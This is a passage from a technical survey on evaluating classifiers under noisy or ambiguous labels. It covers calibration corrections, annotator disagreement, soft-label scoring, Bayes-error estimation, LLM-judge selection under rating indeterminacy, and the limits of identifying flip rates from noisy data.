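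Lehner reports that the method gave reasonable estimates in simulations under a range of conditions. With real cases, differences in difficulty could again be a problem. Experts are more likely to be unanimous on easy cases, and the system is probably more accurate on those too, so its accuracy there may be a poor estimate of its accuracy on hard cases.

### Measuring calibration with several unreliable labels

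Noisy labels also distort checks of a classifier's predicted probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives each case in a group a 0.8 probability of being a 1, and 80% of them are true 1s. A labeller with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 will label 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them as 1, so the classifier will look overconfident by 6 percentage points.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* corrects for this by replacing each label Ỹ with (Ỹ − ρ0)/J, which applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to one label at a time. With the labeller above, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125, so the group's average is 0.74 × 1.125 − 0.26 × 0.125 = 0.8, which is the correct value. The paper then uses the corrected labels to calculate the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and the share of true 1s.

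The paper estimates the flip rates from how often the annotators agree. With three or more annotators, it uses Dawid and Skene's model. With two, it uses Hui and Walter's method, which needs two populations, and creates them by splitting the test set into cases with high and low classifier scores. The classifier doesn't have to be well calibrated, but true 1s must be more common in one group than in the other.

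The method requires independent annotators whose error rates within each class are the same at every classifier score. Constant error rates are a strong assumption, because cases with scores near 0.5 are often the hardest for people too.

When simulated data met these assumptions, estimated flip rates gave nearly the same results as known ones, with three annotators and up to 8,000 cases. For a perfectly calibrated classifier and 8,000 cases, using half the cases to estimate the flip rates and the other half to measure calibration gave an average error of 2.0 points. Using all the cases for both reduced this to 1.3 points.

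A second experiment tested recalibration, which adjusts a classifier's stated probabilities after training. It used four public datasets, with simulated errors from two to four annotators. The adjustment grouped cases by stated probability and replaced that probability with the group's average label. The table gives the calibration error against the original, error-free labels:

| Dataset | Before | Adjusted to noisy labels | Adjusted to corrected labels |
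|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 points | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 points | 9.1 points | 1.5 points |
| HMDA | 6.4 points | 11.4 points | 0.8 points |
| MEPS | 10.7 points | 10.6 points | 2.4 points |

Adjusting to the noisy labels made calibration worse on three of the four datasets, while correcting the labels first greatly improved it on all four. But with temperature scaling, which changes all the probabilities through a single parameter, the error on MEPS rose to 12.1 points despite the correction.

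The third experiment used real human errors, from three people who labelled each image in CIFAR-10. These errors were not guaranteed to be independent or to occur at constant rates. Adjusting the classifier to the uncorrected labels improved its calibration when measured against the annotators' labels but worsened it when measured against the dataset's original labels. The corrected measure stayed close to the calibration measured against the original labels and correctly showed that the adjustment had made it worse. However, the task was only to tell animals from vehicles, so confusing a cat with a dog didn't count as an error, and annotators seem most likely to make the same mistakes when classes are similar.

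## When annotators disagree because the case is ambiguous

Methods that estimate annotators' reliability usually assume that each case has one true class and that anyone who gives a different label is mistaken. Suppose ten dermatologists look at a photograph of a dark spot on the skin, and six say "melanoma" while four say "mole". Dawid and Skene's model would estimate which group is wrong. But the photograph may not show which it is, and then the 60/40 split could describe the case better than either label.

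### What would end the disagreement?

We can separate error from ambiguity by asking what would make the annotators agree. If better or more careful annotators would agree from the same material, the disagreement came from error. If they would agree only after learning more about the case, the case has a true class but x doesn't determine it. If neither would help, there may be no single right answer.

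The photographs in CIFAR-10 are only 32 by 32 pixels, so even careful annotators will disagree about some of them, such as a brown smudge that could be a cat or a dog. The original full-size photograph would probably show which it is. This kind of disagreement differs from labeling an obvious truck "dog", which is a mistake that a more careful annotator would avoid.

A better dermatologist can help settle the label of a skin photograph up to a point, and a biopsy helps more, but even a biopsy doesn't always end the disagreement. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight expert pathologists examined tissue from 792 suspected melanomas. All eight agreed on 424, and at least five agreed on 720. For melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73.

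Readers may disagree about whether a comment is toxic because context is missing or because the definition of "toxic" is incomplete. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the first ambiguity and the second vagueness. Learning that an insult was a joke between friends might end the disagreement. But readers who know the whole context may still disagree about whether a crude attack on a politician is toxic. A more precise definition could make them agree, but they would then be answering a different question.

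Asking the same people twice is a partial way to run this test. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling errors into the difficulty of the case, stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing lapses, for example from fatigue. An annotator who calls a claim true on Monday and false on Tuesday has probably had a lapse. If one annotator calls it true both times and another calls it false both times, their disagreement is stable. One of them may lack the relevant knowledge, if the claim is medical, for example, but when annotators disagree about whether a comment is toxic, both may be right by their own standards. Chew and colleagues therefore also model tasks in which each annotator has a separate truth, and offer a diagnostic for whether this model or one with a single shared truth fits the data better.

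Another approach is to ask experts why the annotators disagreed. Stutz and colleagues informally asked two dermatologists about skin cases with especially uncertain labels. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to annotator mistakes.

A classifier's own uncertainty is less help in telling mislabelled images from difficult ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* gives an example in which a network's uncertainty followed almost the same course throughout training for a mislabelled image of a mole and a correctly labelled but difficult one.

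### Scoring against a distribution of labels

Let c be the share of annotators who choose class 1. An evaluator who wants to keep the disagreement can use c where the conditional risk uses η(x). Under 0-1 loss, this gives the expected accuracy, which is the share of annotators who gave the same answer as the classifier. For a classifier that forecasts a probability q of class 1, the log loss averaged over the annotators' answers is called cross-entropy, and its formula is the one for expected log loss with c in place of η(x). The expected Brier score is

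c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

Both losses are lowest at q = c. The term c(1 − c) in the Brier score comes from the disagreement, so no forecast can remove it.

With "melanoma" as class 1, the ten dermatologists give c = 0.6. A majority vote would turn this into a label of 1:

| | Against the majority vote | Against the 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answering "melanoma" | 1 | 0.6 |
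| Accuracy of answering "mole" | 0 | 0.4 |
| Log loss or cross-entropy, forecast 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| Log loss or cross-entropy, forecast 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| Log loss or cross-entropy, forecast 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.754 |
| Brier score, forecast 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Brier score, forecast 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Brier score, forecast 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The forecast of 0.9 scores best of the three against the majority vote but worst against the annotators' split. Even the forecast of 0.4, which favours the less popular answer, scores better against the split because it is closer to 0.6.

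The majority vote loses even more information when some errors are worse than others. Suppose only four of the ten annotators say "melanoma", and a missed melanoma has a loss of 20 while a false alarm has a loss of 1. If the shares are good estimates of the class probabilities, answering "mole" has a conditional risk of 0.4 × 20 = 8, and answering "melanoma" has a risk of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Scoring against the majority vote would still assign "mole" zero loss.

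Keeping the split can also change which classifier scores higher. On a 60/40 case, giving the less popular answer loses a whole point under the majority vote, but only 2c − 1 = 0.2 points of expected accuracy. Suppose classifier A goes against the majority on 30 such cases, and classifier B does so on 10 unanimous cases. Under the majority vote, A makes 30 errors and B makes 10. Scored against the annotators' label distributions, A loses 6 points compared with always giving the popular answer, and B loses 10.

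*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that experts can hardly ever score well unless the reference answers are highly certain, and that an expert and a random labeller may score alike when the answers are uncertain. With two classes, for example, someone who always gives the more popular answer has an expected accuracy of 95% where annotators split 95/5, but only 60% where they split 60/40. A coin toss has an expected accuracy of 50% in both cases. Averaging over all cases hides this difference, so it is useful to report accuracy separately for cases with high and low agreement.

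Human scores on the same cases help too, because a low score may be as good as anyone can get. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one of a case's three dermatologists at a time, so that the one left out can be compared with the models. Because of how the public dataset stores diagnoses, only 78 of the 318 cases in which all three had found the photographs good enough to grade were usable. These 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the other 240, so scores on them are a poor guide to how people or models would do on typical photographs.

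### When the distribution is uncertain too

Even if six out of ten dermatologists vote "melanoma", c may not be 0.6 among all dermatologists. If c were 0.5, six or more out of ten would still vote "melanoma" 38% of the time. Stutz and colleagues therefore use a statistical model to infer a range of possible distributions over the classes, rather than a single one, and average the accuracy over that range.

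A parameter called reliability controls how wide the range is. The more the annotators are trusted, the higher the reliability and the closer the possible distributions stay to the one estimated from the annotations. In one version of the method, the possible distributions follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over sets of proportions. With two classes and a 60/40 split, the probability of melanoma follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.6γ and 0.4γ, where γ is the reliability.

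For each possible distribution, the method takes the most probable class as the right answer. A classifier's accuracy on the case is the share of draws in which its answer is right:

| Reliability γ | Accuracy of answering "melanoma" | Accuracy of answering "mole" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

Stutz and colleagues' accuracy accounts for doubt about which class is most probable. At unlimited reliability, it is the same as ordinary accuracy against the majority vote, whereas the expected accuracy stays at 0.6 however much the evaluator trusts the annotators. If a thousand reliable dermatologists split 60/40, there is hardly any doubt about which class is most probable, but the case is still ambiguous. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add stricter scores that also take less probable classes into account.

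The paper's main test used photographs of skin problems, with 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist gave a partly ranked list of possible diagnoses. The usual procedure weights the conditions on each list by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, adds up the weights, and takes the condition with the highest total as the truth. The 2025 revision of the paper points out that this procedure ignores both the doubt a single expert expresses by listing several conditions and the disagreement between experts.

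In one case, six annotators mostly favoured either melanoma or hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Classifier A's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, while classifier B's included both. Hemangioma had the highest total weight, so ordinary scoring would count both classifiers as right. A's suggestions included the most probable condition in 70% of the draws from one of Stutz and colleagues' two models, and B's did in all of them. For the other model, the figures were 52% and 99%.

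Stutz and colleagues compared four classifiers on the whole test set, with 1,000 draws for each case. In at least a quarter of the cases, the most probable condition was considerably uncertain. At medium reliability, top-three accuracy (how often a classifier's three suggestions include the most probable condition) varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. A small lead for one classifier could therefore be an accident of how the annotations were combined, though comparing classifiers on the same draws removes some of this variation.

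The stricter scores required a classifier to name exactly the two or three most probable conditions. All four classifiers did much worse on these scores, and their ranking changed. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but the risk level of many cases was still unclear, which makes "accuracy on high-risk cases" hard to define.

Nobody knows the right reliability, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. In the revision, they conclude that standard evaluation severely overestimates performance on this dataset, but treating the truth as certain can be acceptable in many other applications.

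CIFAR-10H has much less uncertainty. It contains 47 to 63 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Stutz and colleagues count 178 of these images (1.8%) as uncertain, though the first version of their paper incorrectly gives the percentage as 0.2%.

### Estimating the Bayes error from soft labels

Soft labels, which give a probability or a share of votes instead of a single class, can also show how well any classifier could do. With two classes, the Bayes error is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the chance that the more probable answer is wrong. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by putting the soft labels into the same formula:

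estimated Bayes error = mean of min(c, 1 − c)

Four cases with soft labels of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 contribute 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which average to an estimated Bayes error of 17.5%. The calculation doesn't use the images or a trained classifier, so a hospital could do it without sharing patients' data. If the soft labels are the true class probabilities, an estimate from 10,000 of them is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with at least 95% probability.

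With only a few annotators per case, the estimate tends to be too low. Suppose η(x) = 0.5 and three annotators each independently label the case positive with that probability. They split two to one in three quarters of such cases and are unanimous in the rest, so min(c, 1 − c) averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. With 50 annotators it averages 0.44.

If a classifier's error is clearly below the Bayes error, it may have seen the test labels. Ishida and colleagues split CIFAR-10's classes into two groups in four ways, such as animals against artefacts, and used CIFAR-10H to estimate the Bayes error for each split. A Vision Transformer's test error was below the estimate for all four splits.

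Having too few annotators can't explain why the network's error was below the estimate, because that would make the estimate too low, not too high. Ishida and colleagues suspected that the network had adapted too closely to the test set. It made more errors on a version of the test set without images duplicated from the training set, and many more on a newly collected test set, but even on the new set its error stayed below the estimate.

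Ishida and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to differences in how the two sets of labels were produced. CIFAR-10's creators found the images by searching the web for class names, shrank them, and then asked people to remove mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes. They were less certain, which raised the estimated Bayes error. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn at random from CIFAR-10H, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

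Comparing a test error with an estimated Bayes error therefore makes sense only if the test labels and soft labels come from the same process. For Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale images of clothing, Ishida and colleagues collected several labels per image and used them to produce both the test labels and the soft labels. A standard network had an error of 3.85%, just above the estimated Bayes error of 3.48%, so its score was good but plausible.

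Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) extend the method in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They prove that having few annotators always biases the estimate downward, and that this bias shrinks quickly as annotators are added unless many cases are close to 50/50. For CIFAR-10H, their upper limit on the size of the bias is 0.28 percentage points. The earlier limit was 55.7 points, which was useless because the Bayes error can't exceed 50%.

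That limit is too low for CIFAR-10H, however. It assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels. The CIFAR-10H estimate is higher than this and can only be biased downward, so the Bayes error for those labels is presumably higher too. If it could be as high as 1%, the same formula would allow a bias of about 1.4 points.

Ushio and colleagues also correct soft labels that are systematically distorted, for example because annotators are underconfident. Their method, isotonic calibration, needs one ordinary label per case from the process that produces the test labels. It sorts the cases by soft label, then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels.

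Suppose five cases have soft labels of 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.7, and ordinary labels of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The raw soft labels give an estimated Bayes error of 35%. The third and fourth ordinary labels are in the wrong order for a never-decreasing sequence, so the method averages them. The new probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which give an estimate of 20%. (Five cases are far too few in practice.)

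With enough cases, the estimate converges to the Bayes error if the distorted soft labels still rank the cases correctly. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee convergence. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier that always outputs 0.5 would give an estimated Bayes error of 50%, even if the true error were zero.

Both papers apply the method to the machine-learning conference ICLR, using reviewers' scores as soft labels and accept-or-reject decisions as ordinary labels. Ishida and colleagues' estimates of the Bayes error range from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. The labels record what the conference decided, not whether the papers were good, so the estimates measure how hard it is to predict a decision from the scores. Ushio and colleagues interpret the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one, but a conference that always accepted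 the highest-scoring papers would have a Bayes error of zero even if its reviewers judged quality badly.

### One answer, a distribution, or a score for each group?

One response to disagreement is adjudication, in which a panel settles on a single answer. This makes sense when there is a correct answer and the panel is better placed than the original annotators to find it. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* reports that a panel of eight disagreed with the local pathologists' diagnosis in 14.9% of cases and with the dermatologists' in 33.5%. It suggests that using at least two pathologists, or a virtual panel, could make diagnoses more consistent. Doctors also have to choose a treatment, even when the diagnosis is given as a distribution over labels.

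A panel of annotators may not reach a majority, and a majority may be wrong. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six skin pathologists looked at 73 samples that were either a type of skin cancer or a common wart. They were unanimous on 43 and split three against three on five. In four other cases, most of them favoured "wart" although the recorded diagnosis was cancer. Using the majority's answer instead would change those four labels, but we can't tell from the votes whether the new labels would be more accurate.

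*The problem with the 'truth'* argues for keeping the distribution of opinions when diagnosing endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often point to different conclusions, and experts often describe a level of suspicion instead of saying yes or no. The article suggests that if three radiologists interpret a scan differently, the label could record all three opinions. This preserves information that a forced consensus would discard, although three opinions give only a rough estimate of the probability.

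A single distribution can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 60% of readers find a comment toxic, averaged from 90% in one group and 30% in another of the same size. A classifier that answers "toxic" has an expected accuracy of 0.6 overall, 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. Reporting scores by group reveals this difference. It is most useful when the differences are stable, as in Chew and colleagues' model of separate truths. It also needs many more annotators, because the evaluator has to estimate a distribution for each group, and people within a group may disagree too.

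These approaches suit different purposes, and an evaluator can combine them. A hospital could adjudicate the cases that a biopsy can settle and keep the distribution of annotators' labels for the rest. If the evaluator publishes each annotator's label, other people can compute whichever score they need.

### When several ratings are acceptable

Even a full distribution of votes can miss cases where one person thinks several answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They study its effect on tests of language-model judges, which usually measure how often the judge agrees with people who had to pick one answer.

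Suppose 60% of people choose "toxic" and 40% choose "not toxic". At least two quite different populations could produce this result, if half of the people who find both answers reasonable choose "toxic":

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "toxic" reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Find only "not toxic" reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Find both reasonable | 0% | 80% |
| Choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 60% | 60% |
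| Accept "toxic" as reasonable | 60% | 100% |
| Accept "not toxic" as reasonable | 40% | 80% |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such populations, no matter how many people answer, unless annotators are told what to do when several answers seem reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option for that situation, and another is to ask for a response set, meaning every answer the person considers reasonable.

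People and language models may choose different labels when more than one is reasonable, which can mislead us when we choose a judge. Suppose a person and a judge both rate "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable, but when they must pick one, the person tends to pick "not toxic" and the judge tends to pick "toxic". They will appear to disagree even though they accept the same answers. Another judge could appear more accurate because it also tends to pick "not toxic" in such cases, even if it differs from the person on which labels are reasonable.

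The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, in experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In the toxicity task, forced choice favoured Claude Sonnet 3.5 and ranked Mistral Small, the best judge by response sets, second from last.

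The dataset of online comments behind the toxicity result contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an earlier version of the analysis, they varied this share and measured how often each judge made the same decision as people about whether to filter out a comment. At a share of zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched people's decisions 61% of the time and Mistral Small 6%. At a share of 30%, the figures were 55% and 84%. The best judge therefore depended on a share that nobody had measured, which is a good reason to collect response sets.

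Their simulations also suggest that clear instructions can save money. Judges selected using one rating per item on a fully specified task did as well as judges selected using three ratings per item on an underspecified task.

### Do the annotators' votes give the right probabilities?

A serious objection to soft labels is that the share of annotators who say "melanoma" need not equal P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that the patient has melanoma. The formulas treat each label as a random draw from the class probabilities at x, but people don't usually answer that way. If the probability of melanoma given a photograph is 0.3, ten equally skilled dermatologists may all say "mole" because they think a mole is more likely. Then c is 0 although η(x) is 0.3.

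The scores would therefore be wrong. A classifier that correctly forecasts 0.3 would have a cross-entropy of 0.36 on this case, while one that forecasts 0.01 would have a cross-entropy of 0.01. The case would also contribute nothing to the estimated Bayes error, when it should contribute 0.3. Careless mistakes instead inflate the estimate. If 10% of annotators click the wrong button on an obvious truck, the case appears to have a Bayes error of 0.1 when the true figure is zero.

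Several experts can also be wrong about the same case. On images that neural networks consistently misclassified, the dermatologists in Cino and colleagues' study agreed with the recorded diagnoses hardly more than chance would predict. Cino and colleagues could trace how 254 of these images had been diagnosed, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those diagnoses. Incorrect records therefore probably do not explain most of the disagreement, and the dermatologists' votes would be a poor estimate of the probability of each disease.

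If trusted labels are available, the evaluator can use them to calibrate the votes, as Ushio and colleagues do. Calibration corrects votes that are too extreme or not extreme enough, but it can't restore the right order if experts consistently find harmless spots more suspicious than dangerous ones.

Stutz and colleagues accept that their distributions may not converge to the true class probabilities even with unlimited annotators, because their model of how people annotate may be wrong. They reply that every benchmark relies on such a model, usually an unstated one. Taking a majority vote, for instance, means trusting the annotators completely. Stating the model openly at least lets the evaluator vary the assumptions and see how much the scores change.

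For questions like toxicity, there may be no fact beyond what readers think. The share of readers who find a comment toxic is then a reasonable target in itself, and the main question is whose opinions it represents. Ten annotators from one country can give a precise estimate of opinion there that doesn't hold for the readers the evaluation is meant to cover.

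## What noisy labels cannot reveal

Most corrections for label noise use information beyond a single noisy label per case, such as a sample of trusted labels, known flip rates, or labels from several annotators whose mistakes are independent. Without such information, an evaluator can't determine a classifier's true error rate, however many cases there are.

### Two explanations for the same labels

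Suppose 80% of the cases in some region of the feature space are labelled 1. Every case may be a true 1, with the labeller getting a fifth of them wrong, or a fifth of the cases may be true 0s, with all the labels right. A classifier that predicts 1 throughout the region has a conditional risk of 0 in the first situation and 0.2 in the second.

Any set of labels is equally probable in both situations, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart using only the features and labels. An estimate of 0 or 0.2 from these data may be wrong by 0.2, and an estimate of 0.1 is certainly wrong by 0.1. Collecting more labels of the same kind only lets the evaluator measure the 80% more precisely.

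There are many other possibilities, because the labels determine only one number at x:

η(x)(1 − ρ1) + (1 − η(x))ρ0 = 0.8

This is one equation with three unknowns. Even if both flip rates are below one half, η(x) could be anything from just over 0.6 to 1, so the risk of answering 1 could be anything from 0 to almost 0.4. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) gives this ambiguity as its reason for studying only cases where the flip rates are known and don't depend on x.

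### What one annotator leaves open

Under class-conditional noise, labels from other regions also provide information about the flip rates. This information narrows the possibilities, but *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* proves that with one annotator it generally doesn't leave only one.

Let z be a classifier's score and q(z) the share of cases with that score that the annotator labels 1. The proof requires q to stay away from 0 and 1. Choose any ρ0 below the lowest value of q, and any ρ1 for which 1 − ρ1 is above the highest. Then set

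P(Y = 1 | z) = (q(z) − ρ0) / (1 − ρ1 − ρ0)

This value is always between 0 and 1, so it is a possible class probability, and applying the chosen flip rates to it gives back q(z). Every such choice of flip rates fits the labels equally well.

In the paper's example, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q(z) = 0.35 + 0.3z. The paper compares flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The same formula gives the other two rows of this table, and the last column is for a classifier that answers 1 when z is above 0.5:

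| Both flip rates | True probability of class 1 | Calibration error | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 + 0.3z | 17.5 points | 42.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.3125 + 0.375z | 15.6 points | 40.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 + 0.5z | 12.5 points | 37.5% |
| 0.35 | z | 0 | 25% |

The same labels are thus compatible with a badly calibrated classifier and with a perfectly calibrated one.

When the flip rates are unknown, noisy labels may not be enough to determine which prediction is best. Where 60% of labels are 1, flip rates of ρ0 = 0 and ρ1 = 0.35 imply that 92% of cases are true 1s, while swapping the two rates implies that only 38% are. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) examines this problem for noise that is independent of x given the class.

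More labels per case can solve the identifiability problem. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) puts the requirement at 2C − 1 labels per case for C classes, or three labels for two classes and 19 for ten. Few datasets have that many, so the paper generates the extra labels from each case's nearest neighbours, on the assumption that neighbouring cases are alike.

### Cases whose class is certain

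With one class-conditional annotator, the probability that a case gets the label 1 is ρ0 + J · η(x), where J = 1 − ρ1 − ρ0. It always lies between ρ0 and 1 − ρ1. If some cases are certain to be 0s and others are certain to be 1s, the probability reaches both ends of that range, and the evaluator can read off the flip rates:

ρ0 = lowest probability of the label 1

ρ1 = 1 − highest probability of the label 1

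Researchers call such cases anchor points. The evaluator has to know that they exist, but doesn't have to know in advance which cases they are. In the table above, the label probability ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, so an evaluator who assumes there are anchor points would choose the last row. That choice would be badly wrong if the labels were perfect and no case was certain.

The minimum and maximum are also hard to estimate. Menon, in *Learning from noisy binary labels*, warns that an overly simple model can give any range of probabilities. A linear logistic model, for example, can output probabilities close to 1 for extreme feature values whatever the flip rates are. A few outliers can also distort the range, so Menon suggests using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum.

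Without anchor points, the range of label probabilities still gives upper limits on the flip rates. If the label probability is as low as 0.02 in one region and as high as 0.98 in another, neither flip rate can exceed 0.02. In a third region, where 80% of the labels are 1, η(x) must then be between about 0.796 and 0.816, so most of the zeros there are correct. This argument requires the flip rates to be the same in all three regions.

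*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) states the anchor-point condition in terms of each class's feature distribution. Two classes are mutually irreducible if neither distribution is a mixture containing some share of the other. For continuous features, this means that the ratio of the two densities gets arbitrarily close to zero in some places and arbitrarily large in others. Menon notes that mutual irreducibility is equivalent to having anchor points.

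Ordinary-looking data can violate irreducibility. Two normal distributions with different means satisfy it only if they have the same standard deviation. Suppose a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, with means one unit apart. The density of class 1 is then never less than 42% of the density of class 0. Even if every label were right, a method that assumes irreducibility would estimate that 42% of the cases labelled 1 were really 0s. With means five units apart, the estimate would be 0.8%, so irreducibility can be a good approximation when the classes are well separated.

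The total noise level is α + β, where α is the share of cases labelled 1 that are truly 0, and β is the share of cases labelled 0 that are truly 1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any two different distributions of labelled data there is exactly one irreducible explanation with a total noise level below 1, so the labels can't be used to refute the assumption of irreducibility. They also prove that this explanation has the highest total noise level that the data allow.

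The assumption therefore makes any classifier that does better than chance look more accurate than it is, because attributing more disagreement to the labels lowers the corrected balanced error. In the example with means one unit apart, a classifier with a true balanced error of 35% would get a corrected figure of 24%, which is lower than the best possible balanced error for those data, about 30%.

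Blanchard and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a rule for removing noise should satisfy four requirements. It should work for all pairs of distributions, treat the classes symmetrically, respond continuously to changes in the noise, and recover its own solutions after a little noise is added. They prove that only the rule that chooses the irreducible explanation satisfies all four. This is a good reason to prefer that explanation by default, but the true classes may still overlap too much for the assumption to hold.

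Another option is to assume a formula for how the classes differ. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, give a counterexample much like the ones above, in which mixing a little of class 0 into class 1 and adjusting the flip rates leaves the observed data unchanged. They then assume that the logarithm of the density ratio is a linear function of chosen features, and prove that this identifies the flip rates and class probabilities if the features are linearly independent. The result depends on the formula being right, and *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* warns that slight deviations from such a formula can greatly change the estimated flip rates.

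### When label errors depend on x

All of these methods assume that, once the true class is fixed, label errors are independent of x. This is plausible in Blanchard and colleagues' main application, distinguishing neutrons from gamma rays by the electrical pulses they produce in a detector. Nobody can obtain a pure sample of neutrons, because the nuclear reactions that emit them also emit gamma rays. The label records which source was in front of the detector, regardless of the pulse, so there is no obvious reason for errors to depend on the pulse's shape. Errors can depend on x when the person labeling looks at it, as a radiologist does. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one.

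With one noisy label per case, no test can rule out class-conditional noise, because perfect labels are a special case of it. The share of cases labeled 1 at each x could always be the true share, η(x).

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) describes a test for the narrower question of whether the two flip rates are equal, and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) develops tests of the same kind. Both papers assume that the noise doesn't depend on x. The user needs outside knowledge to supply cases whose true class probability is about one half, which both papers, confusingly, also call "anchor points". The label of such a case is 1 with probability ½ + (ρ0 − ρ1)/2, so the flip rates differ if the share of these cases labeled 1 clearly differs from one half. The tests can't show whether the flip rates vary with x.

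If the flip rates vary with x, each x has its own equation with three unknowns, and labels from one region no longer constrain the flip rates in another. Anchor points may then be especially misleading, since a case whose class is certain from x is often easy for the labeller too. Suppose a radiologist correctly labels 98% of mammograms with an unmistakable tumour but only half of the cancers in very dense tissue, and never labels a cancer-free image "cancer". If 20% of some group of dense images carry the label "cancer", the true share is 40%. An evaluator who applied the 2% miss rate from the unmistakable tumours would estimate 20.4%, and so underestimate the risk of answering "no cancer" by almost half.

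Estimation methods still commonly assume class-conditional noise, although real label errors often depend on the input, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out. For example, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate the noise matrix from noisy data alone, and defends it by citing good practical results even where the noise may depend on the input. Those results are encouraging for training, but estimating conditional risk accurately requires accurate flip rates in every region, which training a good classifier does not.

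Some methods let the noise matrix vary from case to case but restrict how it varies. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that cases with similar features have similar matrices. *MIND* (2026) builds each case's matrix as a weighted average of a few basic ones, with weights that depend on the features. Similarity alone can't distinguish the two explanations in the 80% example, because under both the flip rates are constant throughout the region, so a further assumption is needed.

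A common assumption is that x fully determines the true class. Diochnos covers one such model, Massart noise, in which the error rate can vary with x but stays below a limit under one half. The majority label at each x is then always right, so every case in the region where 80% of labels are 1 is a true 1. The assumption rules out the possibility that cases with the same x have different true classes, which is reasonable for clear photographs of cats and dogs but not for mammograms.

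### One label at each point

Even perfect labels don't reveal the conditional risk at a single x if the features are continuous. No two mammograms have exactly the same pixels, so a test set contains at most one label at each x. That label shows whether a classifier's prediction of 1 is right, but one outcome can't distinguish a conditional risk of 0.05 from one of 0.5.

Estimating a case's class probability η(x) from similar cases assumes that those cases have similar class probabilities. Suppose 80% of the cases in a region are true 1s. Every x there could have η(x) = 0.8, or every x could have a fixed class, with the 0s scattered so finely among the 1s that no sample shows a pattern. As long as no x occurs twice, the data look the same either way.

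Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers methods that give an interval for η(x) at a new x and guarantee that it contains the true value with, say, 90% probability, whatever the distribution of the data. The guarantee holds only on average over new cases, so an interval may fail more often for some x than for others. Barber proves that when no single x has positive probability, these intervals must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time, because the guarantee must hold even if every x has a fixed class.

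The intervals therefore have to be wide. If η(x) is the same everywhere, their average length at 90% confidence is at least:

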